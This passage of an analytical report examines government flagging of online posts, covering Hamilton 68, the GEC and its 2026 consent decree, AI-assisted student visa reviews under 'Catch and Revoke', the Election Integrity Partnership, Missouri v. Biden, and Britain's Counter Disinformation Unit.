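The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* explains how the group chose the accounts on its list. The group started with apparent bots, openly pro-Russian users and their followers, and accounts that spread disinformation alongside Russian state media. It then scored surrounding accounts, partly with machine learning, by how closely they interacted with these networks. The group estimated that the list was at least 98% accurate, so up to 12 accounts might not belong.

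That figure measured whether an account was relevant to the network, not whether it was Russian. The methodology stated plainly that Russia did not control all of the accounts and that some users did not know they were part of the network. Reporters tended to omit this qualification and write about "Russian bots".

Twitter's staff worked out the list from the website's requests for data. In February 2018 Roth wrote that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian, nor strongly bots" but "generally right-leaning users", according to InfluenceWatch, an advocacy-run site. He objected that real people had been "unilaterally labeled Russian stooges without evidence or recourse", and suggested telling the group that Twitter would release the list if the group didn't. The Twitter Files' *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (2023) recounts that colleagues worried about taking on a politically connected organisation.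 So Twitter didn't tell the people on the list either.

The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied in a fact sheet that it had never called all the accounts Russian and had repeatedly corrected reporters who did. Its website mostly picked up discussion of Ukraine, Russia and Syria, and on Syria and Ukraine the accounts linked most often to RT, the Russian state broadcaster. These points are a fair defence of the aggregate data. But the fact sheet also says that the team did not individually verify every account, which is hard to reconcile with its original claim to have manually reviewed the final list.

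The group retired Hamilton 68 in December 2018. Its successor tracks only official and state-backed accounts, so nobody has to guess who runs them. The group never gave the Hamilton 68 list to a platform or government, which limited the harm to headlines about unnamed accounts. The GEC, by contrast, gave the names of the accounts it suspected to a company that could remove them.

### The Daily Wire case and what the settlement allows

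Republicans came to see the GEC as a censor of Americans. In 2023 the state of Texas and two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the State Department. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*, explains that they objected to the GEC's support for NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, two organisations that rate news outlets and had called the two outlets unreliable. Advertisers use such ratings, and the outlets said they had lost revenue and reach. The complaint was not mainly about account lists.

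The link between the GEC and those losses was indirect. The Global Disinformation Index won $100,000 in a GEC competition in 2021, and the GEC listed NewsGuard in an online directory of tools against disinformation. NewsGuard declared that no State Department money had paid for its ratings of American outlets. The plaintiffs answered that promoting the company, or funding its other work, was enough to make the government responsible. The judge refused to dismiss the case and allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence, but never ruled on whether they were right.

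Congress defunded the GEC in late 2024, and the State Department closed its successor in April 2025. The Trump administration was now the defendant in a case whose accusations it agreed with, and it settled in April 2026. The Justice Department said the settlement was "righting the historic wrong" of the Biden years, although the lists of Chinese and Russian accounts dated from Trump's first term.

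Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, argues that the government wanted to lose. She has a stake in the dispute because she helped lead the Election Integrity Partnership, a research consortium to which the GEC sent tips in 2020. But she is right that a consent decree, a court-enforceable agreement between the parties, is not a finding that the plaintiffs proved their case. In *Missouri v. Biden*, a separate lawsuit about government pressure on platforms, a federal appeals court found "no indication" that GEC officials had flagged specific content for censorship (DiResta, 2026, *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation*).

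The agreement, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Consent Decree* (2026), runs until 31 January 2036 and binds only the State Department. The department may not use electronic tools to "knowingly or intentionally" suppress, censor, demonetise or downgrade the protected speech of Americans or of news outlets operating in the United States. It also may not ask others to do so, fund or promote tools meant for that purpose, or work towards it with foreign governments or private groups. Its grants must require recipients who build tools against foreign threats to make reasonable efforts not to affect American speech by accident, for example by blocking the tools' use in the United States.

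The department may still use such tools internally to identify foreign threats to national security, and may work with foreign governments against them. It may recommend tools that show where foreign governments' content comes from and whether it is authentic. Officials may criticise anyone's speech and encourage people to show restraint.

The words "knowingly or intentionally" don't cover an official who sends a platform a list of supposed Chinese bots, believing it is accurate, when an American is on it by mistake. The duty to avoid accidental suppression applies to grant recipients but not to the department's own lists. The decree would therefore do little to prevent a repeat of May 2020. The work is resuming, and in August 2026 a State Department contractor advertised for an analyst to study foreign propaganda and map bot networks.

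The decree also does not protect most foreign students. It covers "Americans" and domestic news outlets, and it does not limit the government's power to investigate crimes or threats to national security.

### Catch and Revoke

In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio was launching a programme called "Catch and Revoke" to cancel the visas of foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. Officials told Axios that it would include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts (*State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students*, 2025). The reviews would look mainly for signs of sympathy with terrorism after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. A post that appeared to endorse the attack and looked "pro-Hamas" could be grounds for revoking a visa. A senior official said it would be negligent to ignore publicly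 available information.

Free-speech and pro-Palestinian groups objected that AI could not be relied on to judge posts about the long and complicated Israeli-Palestinian conflict, according to Dawn's *Rights advocates concerned by reported US plan to use AI* (2025). Even with a false positive rate of 1%, a review of 50,000 students would wrongly flag about 500 of them.

It is unclear how much AI contributed. The best evidence on how the government chose its targets comes from a July 2025 trial in a lawsuit brought by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association. It describes analysts going through a website. AAUP's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Findings of Fact and Requested Rulings of Law* (2025) is one side's account, but it cites officials' sworn testimony throughout.

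In early March 2025 the leaders of Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), told its intelligence office to write reports on student protesters. They directed the office to more than 5,000 people listed on the website of Canary Mission, an anonymously run pro-Israel group that profiles people it accuses of hatred of Israel, Jews or the United States. Peter Hatch, who headed the office, created a "Tiger Team" to work through the names. According to The Hill's *Student protesters selected for investigation drawn from pro-Israel website*, the team's analysts came from work on terrorism, cybercrime and global trade. At least 75% of the team's leads came from Canary Mission. Hatch reviewed about 200 reports himself and acknowledged that many were about students whom nobody suspected of a crime.

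The analysts checked facts but not accusations. If Canary Mission said that a student had written an antisemitic article, they confirmed that the student had written it but did not judge whether it was antisemitic. "We don't make assessments," Hatch testified. The reports went to HSI's National Security Division, which turned them into letters to the State Department. The division relied only on the report when it referred Mahmoud Khalil, a leader of the protests at Columbia University. According to the AAUP, the State Department added no vetting of its own. If so, an accusation from an anonymous website passed through three offices, each of which could assume that another had tested it, a pattern that resembles automation bias but doesn't require a computer.

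It is also a clear example of Citron's censorship creep. HSI designed these reports to analyse criminals and criminal networks, and Hatch could not recall anyone previously asking his office to review protest activity.

The process could move quickly. HSI wrote its report on Khalil, a lawful permanent resident, on 6 March 2025 and referred him to the State Department the next day. On 8 March Rubio declared him deportable, and agents arrested him that evening in the lobby of his apartment building. Rubio's memo cited a provision that covers "beliefs, statements, or associations that are otherwise lawful". He later justified the decision by saying Khalil had negotiated on behalf of people who had taken over a campus and vandalised buildings. A Columbia professor testified that Khalil had tried to broker a peaceful end to the encampment and that nobody had ever accused him of a crime.

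Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, had done even less to attract attention. In March 2024 she co-wrote an article in the student newspaper urging the university to take seriously student resolutions that, among other things, called on it to sell investments tied to Israel. The article was the only evidence for her Canary Mission profile's claims about her activism. HSI attached the profile to its report, a State Department official revoked her visa, and agents arrested and detained her.

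Within three months the criteria had widened from support for Hamas to include hostility towards the American government. In a June 2025 cable, Rubio told consular officers to review the entire online presence of everyone applying for a student or exchange visa. The cable listed hostility towards the "citizens, culture, government, institutions, or founding principles of the United States" as potentially derogatory. Officers also had to consider whether applicants with a history of political activism would continue it in the United States, and whether private accounts suggested evasiveness.

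### AAUP v. Rubio

The AAUP and its allies had sued in March 2025. On 30 September the federal district court in Massachusetts held that officials had pursued a policy of arresting, detaining and deporting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian protest in order to chill such speech. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a summary by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the court held that the policy violated the First Amendment because it discriminated by viewpoint, and that it was arbitrary under administrative law.

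The government maintained that immigration law allowed it to act. Rubio relies on a clause in a 1952 statute that permits deporting noncitizens whose presence could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*.

In January 2026 the judge, William Young, declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He added a "sanction" that would let members of the two associations quickly challenge any adverse change to their immigration status, but the appeals court suspended that part. One issue in the appeal is whether immigration statutes barred him from hearing the case. The AAUP (2026) argued in August that they did not, and that noncitizens keep their right to political speech even when the government is trying to deport them. The government answered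 on 29 October, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's page for the *Government's Response and Reply* (2026). Briefing was complete by the end of November, but the appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument.

In a separate case in August 2026, another federal judge, Noël Wise, ruled that the administration's policies of deporting foreign students over their speech were unconstitutional (Spitalniak, 2026, *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

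### How far the two programmes are alike

Both programmes treated a person's opinions or contacts as a sign of loyalty to a hostile foreign power or group, and the legal justification for both rested on the word "foreign". But they were prone to different errors. The GEC had to guess who was behind an account, and its list included Western officials and reporters because following Chinese diplomats is weak evidence of working for them. In 2025 the government knew who the students were, but had to judge what they meant and whether criticism of Israel amounted to support for Hamas.

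Company records can expose the first kind of error, as they did at Twitter. No comparable records exist for checking the second kind, and a better detector of fake accounts would not have helped Öztürk.

The GEC's flags also went to a company that had its own information and no duty to act on them. A genuine user on the Chinese list risked a suspended account, though Twitter's scepticism made that unlikely. In 2025 HSI sent its referrals to the State Department, which had ordered the wider campaign and could revoke visas itself. Someone flagged in error could be detained and lose the right to live in the country, and a judge made the first independent check only after the arrest. A government that penalises people directly would need far higher precision than one that sends notices to a sceptical company. Nothing in the trial evidence suggests that officials measured precision.

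The public also knows more about the deportation policy than about the GEC's lists. A court heard two weeks of evidence about the policy, including testimony from the officials who ran it. No trial has tested the claim that the GEC censored Americans, and most of the details about its lists come from emails that a critic selected. On 16 April 2025, a month after Khalil's arrest, Rubio wrote in The Federalist that protecting free speech required dismantling the "censorship industrial complex", his term for bodies such as the GEC.

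Khalil and Öztürk at least knew what had happened to them and could go to court. Most people on the GEC's list did not know about it until Taibbi published it. A student abroad who is refused a visa after a consular officer reads her posts is even harder to protect, because she may never learn which post counted against her and American courts rarely review such refusals.

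## US election flagging in 2020 and Missouri v. Biden

While the GEC was sending Twitter lists of supposed foreign accounts, election officials across the United States were reporting posts by Americans. In the autumn of 2020, a county clerk who saw a false polling date on Facebook could report it to a non-profit organisation, and a federal agency might then forward the report to Facebook. University researchers and the FBI also sent notices to the platforms. In 2022 two Republican-led states sued over these channels and over the Biden administration's demands about COVID-19 posts. Their case, *Missouri v. Biden*, reached the Supreme Court, which never decided whether officials had violated the Constitution. The case ended in a settlement in March 2026. Although it is named after Biden, all the flagging of posts about the 2020 vote took place while Donald Trump was president.

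### Switchboarding and the FBI's tips

More than 10,000 local jurisdictions run American elections, and a small office could hardly maintain contacts at every social media company. In 2020, officials could instead send posts they found to the Election Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), run by the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS). CIS and its partners then forwarded them to the relevant platforms, according to *The Long Fuse* (2021), a report by the Election Integrity Partnership, whose researchers worked alongside this channel.

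One of those partners was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect voting systems from hackers. CISA forwarded other people's reports, a practice it called "switchboarding". According to the Supreme Court's ruling in the states' lawsuit, *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), CISA's messages typically said that the agency would take no action, favourable or unfavourable, based on a company's decision. CISA stopped switchboarding in mid-2022.

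The FBI met directly with several platforms before the 2020 election and the 2022 midterms, and alerted them to false posts about voting and to foreign influence campaigns. The platforms removed about half of what it flagged, according to *State of Missouri v. Biden* (2023), the Fifth Circuit appeals court's ruling in the same lawsuit. That figure covers foreign accounts as well as Americans' posts, so it doesn't show how often the platforms removed Americans' posts that the FBI flagged, but it does suggest that they felt able to refuse the FBI fairly often.

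The FBI message with the largest effect may have been a general warning that flagged no specific post. Shortly before the 2020 election, the bureau warned platforms about a possible Russian "hack-and-leak" operation, in which spies steal documents and publish them. Some companies then banned hacked material. In October several platforms suppressed a New York Post story based on a laptop that had belonged to Joe Biden's son Hunter, because they believed it came from such an operation. The laptop was genuine, and prosecutors used it as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial in 2024. Nobody has shown that the platforms would have let the story run without the warning, but a vague alert from a law enforcement agency can cause false positives that notices about individual posts would not.

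### The Election Integrity Partnership

Four Stanford students who had volunteered as interns at CISA came up with the idea for the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP). No federal agency had a mandate to monitor and correct false claims about elections, least of all claims made by Americans. The students approached the Stanford Internet Observatory, which consulted CISA and recruited three partners: the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, the analytics firm Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The EIP launched on 26 July 2020, a hundred days before the election. At its busiest it had 120 analysts, many of them students.

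It covered only false or misleading claims about voting procedures, attempts to frighten people away from voting, encouragement to commit fraud, and unsupported claims that the results were illegitimate. It excluded attacks on a candidate's character. Unsupported claims about the results were by far the largest category and the closest to ordinary political argument.

Each case became a "ticket" in a shared workspace. For example, on 13 October 2020 a civil society group reported a Facebook post with well-meant advice about marks on ballots that was wrong in some states. A junior analyst answered standard questions about the post, archived it and found that people were copying the text word for word on other platforms. A senior analyst then tagged Facebook and Twitter, which gave their representatives access to the ticket. A manager added CIS so it could warn election officials. An analyst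 kept the ticket open until the platforms replied.

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Opening a ticket when a tip arrived by email | Software |
| Searching for suspect posts | Analysts, using search tools and saved lists of accounts |
| Checking scope, looking for a fact-check, rating severity | Junior analysts |
| Tracing where a claim came from and how far it had spread | Senior analysts |
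| Approving contact with platforms and officials | Managers |
| Deciding what to do about a post | The platform |
| Checking afterwards what had happened to each link | Software |

The EIP used software to route tips and measure results, but people made the judgements, so it was not an automated scanner. This limited its output to 639 in-scope tickets between 3 September and 19 November, 142 of them on election day. A detector like the one in the worked example, which produced 58,500 flags from a million posts, would have overwhelmed 120 analysts in an afternoon.

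People also chose where the Election Integrity Partnership looked for false claims. It assigned analysts to particular states and interest groups, prioritized swing states, and on election day had a team watching extremist communities, mainly those close to white-identity causes. The partnership acknowledged that its tickets reflected the biases of the people who could create them. Its count of false claims therefore can't establish how much each side of politics was spreading.

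### What the platforms did

The EIP's own analysts created 79% of the tickets. CIS supplied 101, or 16%, mostly on behalf of election officials. The CIS reports were more often about things an official could check. Half of all the tickets about fake official accounts came from CIS, as did four of the nine about phishing. In one of those phishing cases, an email posing as the US Election Assistance Commission sent Arizona voters to a fake voting website that asked for their Social Security numbers.

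Of the 639 tickets, 363 tagged an outside organisation. Twitter was tagged in 220 and confirmed that it was looking into 84% of them. Facebook was tagged in 158 and confirmed the same for 76%, while Google and TikTok had far fewer tickets and answered about nine in ten. On 7 December 2020, a program visited all 4,832 links in the tickets and found that platforms had labelled 21%, removed 13%, put 1% behind a warning and taken no visible action on the other 65%. The result depended heavily on the recipient, as TikTok removed 64% of the links the EIP reported to it.

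The 35% figure is rough. The program couldn't tell whether a platform or the author had deleted a post, which would make the figure too high, and it couldn't detect posts that a platform had quietly made less visible, which would make it too low. The figure also doesn't measure the EIP's precision, because a platform might leave up a false claim that broke none of its rules or label a true one.

Precision would have been hard to measure anyway. Analysts found an outside fact-check for only about 42% of the tickets. The rest included posts that few people had seen, incitement to violence, and claims that nobody could readily disprove. About 17% of tickets involved unverifiable claims, such as friend-of-a-friend stories, and 49% involved an exaggerated issue, where the underlying event may well have happened. When two EIP members sorted each ticket by type after the election, their kappa was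 about 0.63. That is higher than the German annotators' 0.43, but the two members still disagreed a good deal, even though they shared a framework and had the finished tickets in front of them.

Platforms acted on about 45% of posts that falsely announced a victory, among the highest rates for any type of post. They were most likely to remove phishing and fake official accounts. A notice from a clerk's office is most useful in these cases, because the clerk knows for certain that the office didn't send the message.

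### Researchers or a proxy for the state

In November 2023 a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee, then under Republican control, published a 104-page report accusing the EIP of being part of a federal censorship operation. In August 2026 Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, repeated the accusation, calling the EIP a "censorship-by-proxy operation". These critics claim that officials who had no power to police Americans' political speech handed the job to universities.

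The best evidence for this reading is in the EIP's own report, which explains that federal agencies lacked authority over false claims from domestic sources and describes this as a gap for non-governmental bodies to fill. The idea for the EIP came from CISA interns, and CISA heard the plan on 9 July, before the launch. Reports that officials sent to EI-ISAC also went into the EIP's system, so the same complaint could reach a platform by two routes and look like two independent warnings. Government partners and platform staff both commented on the ticket about "Sharpiegate", a rumour that felt-tip pens would invalidate ballots. Emails reported in the Washington Examiner's *DHS recommended State Department contact 2020 election 'censorship' group* suggest that the Department of Homeland Security and CISA also pointed the GEC towards the EIP.

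The participants reply that private researchers who tell a company that a post breaks its rules are exercising their own freedom of speech. They chose their topics, wrote most of the tickets and turned down tips from officials. DiResta, who helped lead the EIP, says the GEC filed 15 tickets, 13 of which named a foreign state outlet or proxy, and that EIP analysts raised nine of the 15 with platforms and left six alone. The EIP invited tips from both the Democratic and the Republican national committees. DiResta also rebuts Rogers's use of the figure 475,581 to suggest mass censorship. It was a count, made after the election, of tweets about leaked video calls of left-wing activists. The count measured how widely the story had spread, and the EIP never sent those tweets to Twitter.

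The same case also contains the critics' strongest point, though. A GEC analyst looking for foreign propaganda found tweets about the calls and wrote that a possible link to Americans prevented further investigation, but passed the tweets to the EIP, which faced no such restriction. DiResta notes that the ticket concerned possible foreign amplification and that the analyst later documented a Russian outlet spreading the claims. Even so, a rule against officials examining Americans' posts does little good if they can hand the posts to someone else.

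On the evidence so far, the EIP worked closely with the government but did not take instructions from it. DiResta has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but readers can check much of her account against the tickets that the House subcommittee released as evidence of the opposite. A court dismissed *Hines v. Stamos*, a lawsuit against EIP participants, in the summer of 2026. According to DiResta, years of evidence-gathering had failed to show that the EIP caused the removal of the plaintiffs' posts.

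Independence from the government doesn't resolve the due process objection, however, because the EIP's procedure had steps for informing platforms, officials and journalists but none for informing the post's author.

### Persuasion and coercion

American officials may criticise a post, tell a company that it is false, or ask the company to take it down, but they may not use state power to make the company comply. Informal pressure of that kind is called jawboning, and it is hard to distinguish from persuasion.

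The classic case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1963. A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it wrote to distributors listing titles it considered unsuitable for young people, reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and sent its lists to local police chiefs. Officers then visited to ask what the distributor had done. One distributor withdrew the books, and the publishers sued. The Court held that this was censorship, even though the commission had never penalised anyone and distributors were formally free to ignore it.

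*NRA v. Vullo*, decided four weeks before the ruling in the Missouri case, applied the same rule to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the NRA. The justices agreed unanimously that this, if true, would be unconstitutional coercion. They considered how the official had worded the message, whether she had power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned consequences. According to Midpage's case summary *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the principle of *Vullo* is that government cannot do indirectly what it cannot do directly.

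By these measures, switchboarding differed greatly from Rhode Island's book lists, because CISA does not regulate social media companies and its standard message disclaimed any consequences. The Biden White House's treatment of Facebook in 2021 resembled the book lists much more. One official, annoyed that Facebook had left up a post questioning a vaccine, wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Another told the company that the White House was considering its options. In July 2021 Biden said that platforms were "killing people", and days later a White House official said the administration was reviewing their legal liability.

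The FBI falls somewhere in between. Its tone was polite, but the Fifth Circuit reasoned that a request from a law enforcement agency carries authority of its own. If that is right, a notice can be something like an order because of who sent it, however it is worded.

Under a second test, which does not require a threat, courts can treat a private decision as the government's own if officials "significantly encouraged" it. The Fifth Circuit read this as requiring officials to have active, meaningful control over the decision. Most of the dispute over CISA arose because "significantly encouraged" is vague.

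### From the 2023 injunction to the Supreme Court

Missouri and Louisiana filed their suit in May 2022. Five individuals joined in August: three doctors who had opposed lockdowns or vaccine mandates, the health activist Jill Hines, and Jim Hoft, owner of the website The Gateway Pundit. His site was one of the two that spread the most misinformation in the EIP's data.

On 4 July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty issued a preliminary injunction, a ban that applies while a case continues. It barred many agencies and officials from "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing in any manner" the suppression of protected speech on social media. Its exceptions included notices about posts intended to mislead voters about how to vote. Kokotakis (2023) reported in *District Court Judge Grants Preliminary Injunction in Missouri v. Biden* that the judge refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of a wider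 class of people.

In September, the Fifth Circuit narrowed the injunction to prohibit only coercion and significant encouragement. It dropped the State Department and CISA, among others, and kept the White House, the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the FBI. The Missouri Attorney General (2023) presented the ruling as blocking the White House and the FBI from censoring speech.

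On 3 October, the same three judges withdrew their opinion and issued another that put CISA back under the injunction. *5th Circuit Continues To 5th Circuit* (2023), from Techdirt, a technology news site critical of the court, compares the two opinions. In September the judges had found that CISA's flagging amounted to attempts to convince. In October, on the same record, they found that CISA had likely pressured platforms into adopting policies and had told them whether forwarded posts were true or false, so that the resulting removals were not independent. The second point is an odd one to hold against an election agency, because a platform that receives a flagged post about polling hours needs to know whether the post is correct.

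The Supreme Court suspended the injunction that same month, and on 26 June 2024 it reversed the Fifth Circuit by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that none of the plaintiffs had standing, the personal stake needed to bring a case. To obtain an order governing future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their speech because of something a particular official did. They therefore had to link a particular agency to a particular platform's treatment of a particular topic, and show that the agency had acted first.

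Hoft was the only plaintiff who wanted to speak about elections, so the claims against CISA and the FBI depended on him. He blamed the FBI's hack-and-leak warning for Twitter's removal of a tweet with photographs of Hunter Biden. The tweet was his brother's, and Hoft's own statement showed that Twitter had applied its rule against posting intimate images without consent. He also cited a CISA spreadsheet of flagged posts, but it showed that the EIP, not CISA, had alerted Twitter to an unidentified Gateway Pundit article, and it did not show whether Twitter had acted. CISA had also stopped switchboarding, and the government said CISA would not resume for the 2024 election.

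The Supreme Court also said that many of Doughty's factual findings appeared to be clearly erroneous. For example, he had written that Twitter set up a streamlined process for the White House's "censorship requests". According to the record, Twitter had told an official about a portal for reporting accounts like one that impersonated Biden's granddaughter. The platforms had restricted similar posts before the officials contacted them, and on several occasions told the White House that a flagged post broke no rule. The majority accepted that the government had played a part in at least some of the platforms' decisions, but expressly declined to say whether the Fifth Circuit had used the right test for unlawful pressure.

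Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought the pressure on Facebook was blatantly unconstitutional and that Hines, at least, could sue. He quoted a 2024 House Judiciary Committee report in which a Facebook executive said the company had removed claims that COVID-19 came from a laboratory because "we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more". The FBI and the Department of Energy later judged that origin likely. This is good evidence that pressure can lead a platform to remove a claim that may be true. But Alito deliberately confined his argument to the White House, the Surgeon General and Facebook, and no member of the Court decided whether the 2020 election channels were lawful.

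The ruling makes it hard for people who suspect a government notice to sue. They need to know which official contacted which company about which subject, and when, and normally only the officials and the company know that. In this case the states got the information through an unusually broad order for evidence and a record of more than 26,000 pages, and it still wasn't enough. Barrett noted, however, that past harm would matter much more in a claim for compensation, because the plaintiff would not have to predict what officials will do next.

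### The consent decree of March 2026

The case went back to Doughty, who in November 2024 allowed the plaintiffs to look for more evidence of standing. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump signed an executive order declaring that the previous administration had "trampled free speech rights". As in the Daily Wire case, the government now agreed with the plaintiffs. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* reports that the two sides signed a consent decree on 23 March 2026 and that Doughty approved it.

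The decree's text is much narrower than the 2023 injunction. It binds only the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA. For ten years they may not threaten social media companies with legal, regulatory or economic punishment to make them remove or reduce protected speech, and they may not unilaterally direct or veto a company's moderation decisions. The decree covers only Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, so it excludes TikTok, which removed the highest share of what the EIP reported. It also does not bind the White House or the FBI, although the Fifth Circuit had found that both likely coerced platforms.

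The ban protects only the plaintiffs' own posts, including those of Missouri and Louisiana officials acting in their official capacity, and other users cannot enforce it. The plaintiffs must supply a list of their accounts. If a plaintiff complains, the agency has at least 15 business days to fix the problem. After that, the judge may only order it to withdraw the offending statement and declare the statement void.

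Under the decree, agencies may still give platforms information that the companies "are free to use as they wish", and may say publicly or privately that a post is wrong, as long as they attach no threat. Switchboarding with CISA's old disclaimer would appear to comply. The decree also states that calling speech "misinformation" or "disinformation" does not remove its constitutional protection, which was already the law.

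The parties and their critics disagree about what the settlement proves. In the Justice Department's announcement (2026), Attorney General Pam Bondi said that the Biden administration had "coerced social media companies". The press release cites Doughty's finding that officials had likely caused platforms to ban some of the plaintiffs, but does not mention that the Supreme Court reversed the injunction based on that finding. Missouri's attorney general went further, saying that the decree acknowledges censorship of posts about COVID-19, the laptop and the 2020 election.

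DiResta answers that the decree only repeats what the plaintiffs alleged, and that two of those three subjects date from before Biden took office. The text mostly supports her, since it states that nobody may treat it as an admission or as evidence that the allegations are true. But the introduction gives the other side some support, because it quotes Trump's executive order and then says that the parties are acting to prevent "such censorship" from recurring, as if censorship had been established.

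Her claim that the decree preserves the agencies' right to do what they actually did is convincing for CISA's forwarding, but for the White House's conduct it assumes an answer to a question the Supreme Court left open. Others have judged the decree by its use in future disputes. The Washington Post's editorial board praised it as a precedent for litigants to cite the next time officials bully a company. Public Knowledge, a non-profit group, thought it too narrow and aimed at the wrong risks.

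### What was left for the 2026 midterms

By the time the decree was signed, little remained of the 2020 channels. The Stanford Internet Observatory had closed, after Stanford spent more than a million dollars responding to investigations and lawsuits. In early 2025 Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the Department of Homeland Security ended its funding for EI-ISAC, through which local officials had sent their reports. No court had ordered any of this. The Supreme Court had ruled for the government, and the decree allows the kind of notice CISA used to send.

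The cuts are consistent with the weaker cooperation that DiMolfetta reported before the November 2026 midterms. Researchers continued to warn publicly about Russian campaigns, but those warnings don't give a county clerk a contact at a platform.

The platforms had changed as well. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026), published less than two weeks before the vote, found that they had cut back professional fact-checking and their trust and safety teams, and were relying more on automated systems and user-written notes. The companies had disclosed little about how their new AI tools worked or how far these had replaced human staff. The automated systems may catch a false polling date faster than a clerk could report it, but outsiders can't easily check because no American law requires the companies to give researchers the data.

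## The British government unit that reports posts to platforms

CISA forwarded reports that other people had written, but British officials have searched for suspect posts themselves, decided whether each one broke a platform's rules, and sent notices to the companies. The Counter Disinformation Unit (CDU) did this during the pandemic. Its successor, the National Security and Online Information Team (NSOIT), wrote to TikTok about posts during the riots of August 2024.

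Much of what the public knows about the CDU comes from two witness statements to the official COVID-19 inquiry. Storey (2024), the senior civil servant who oversaw the unit, describes a careful team that reported harmful falsehoods. Carlo (2024), the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, describes officials who kept records of the government's critics. The documents support parts of both accounts.

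### From Salisbury to the pandemic

The government formed its first policy team on disinformation in March 2018, after the nerve-agent attack on Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, when Russia spread false stories to deny its involvement. Officials also worried about elections. In March 2019 the culture department created a Counter Disinformation Cell, which it planned to run only at times of high risk. It tested the cell during that year's European Parliament elections and used it again for the December general election.

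Officials revived the cell on 5 March 2020 in response to COVID-19. Up to 50 people from several departments worked in it at its peak, and during 2020 it became a permanent unit, the CDU. Its remit covered content aimed at British audiences that posed a risk to public health, public safety or national security. The government's definition of disinformation requires intent to deceive, but Storey explains that staff had trouble telling what an author intended, so the unit covered honest mistakes too. From 2022 it worked increasingly on Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

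In October 2023 the government renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team (NSOIT). The following March, a minister told Parliament that the name reflected a revised remit to tackle the greatest national security risks from false information, such as threats from foreign states, according to Powerbase's *Counter Disinformation Unit*. But the team's internal policy also covered public safety and hardly mentioned national security, according to Big Brother Watch's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024).

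### How a post reached a platform

Staff and contractors searched public posts for keywords on topics that ministers had agreed. The main contractor was the AI company Logically, whose contracts for January 2021 to August 2023 were worth about £1.9 million. According to the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, Logically said in its promotional literature that it took in material from over 300,000 media sources and all public posts on the major platforms, then used AI to pick out potentially problematic items. The department paid another AI company, Faculty, £1.3 million for a year of "technical support" on disinformation, starting in April 2022. Neither Storey nor Carlo gives an error rate for any of this software. Only a very small share of all public posts would be disinformation, so high precision would be hard to achieve.

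Logically sent the CDU regular reports, some of which listed posts that might break a platform's terms of service. CDU analysts checked unfamiliar claims against NHS guidance, news sites such as the BBC, or fact-checkers. The analysts could send a notice only if the post was a demonstrable risk to public health, safety or national security and appeared to break the platform's terms. Storey says that a second, more experienced official reviewed every recommendation.

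The Counter Disinformation Unit's compliance policy (2025), which the inquiry published, required analysts to record the claim, how far it had spread and any concern about free expression. They could not use people's names as search terms, or flag posts by journalists, political parties or elected officials. The unit finalised the policy in March 2023, two months after a critical report by Big Brother Watch, though Storey says it wrote down rules staff already followed.

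Twitter, YouTube, Meta and TikTok gave the CDU trusted flagger status under their own voluntary schemes, so they reviewed its notices first but could still reject them. In March 2022 the Russian embassy in London tweeted that the injured women in photographs of a bombed maternity hospital in Mariupol were actors. The CDU reported the tweet under Twitter's rule against denying mass casualties, and Twitter removed it. The author was a foreign state, and reporters on the scene could check the claim.

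The requirement that a post break the platform's terms is a limited safeguard, because the CDU also encouraged platforms to change their terms. It did so in early 2020, when people were damaging phone masts because of rumours that 5G caused COVID-19. In April 2020 Twitter also extended its rules to cover posts that went "directly against guidance from authoritative sources" on public health. The British government issued much of that guidance in Britain, so officials could report a post for contradicting the government and accurately cite Twitter's rule.

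The government said that platforms had found more than 90% of its pandemic referrals in breach of their terms, but Twitter told Big Brother Watch that 58% of the posts the CDU reported to it between November 2020 and February 2023 broke none of its rules. By Twitter's standards, the notices it received had a precision of 42%, even though officials had reviewed them. For both figures to be true of the same period, Twitter could have received at most about 17% of all the notices, and at that share the other platforms would have had to agree with every notice they got. Outsiders can't check this because ministers refused all 19 requests from MPs for the number of notices.

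### Who appeared in the files

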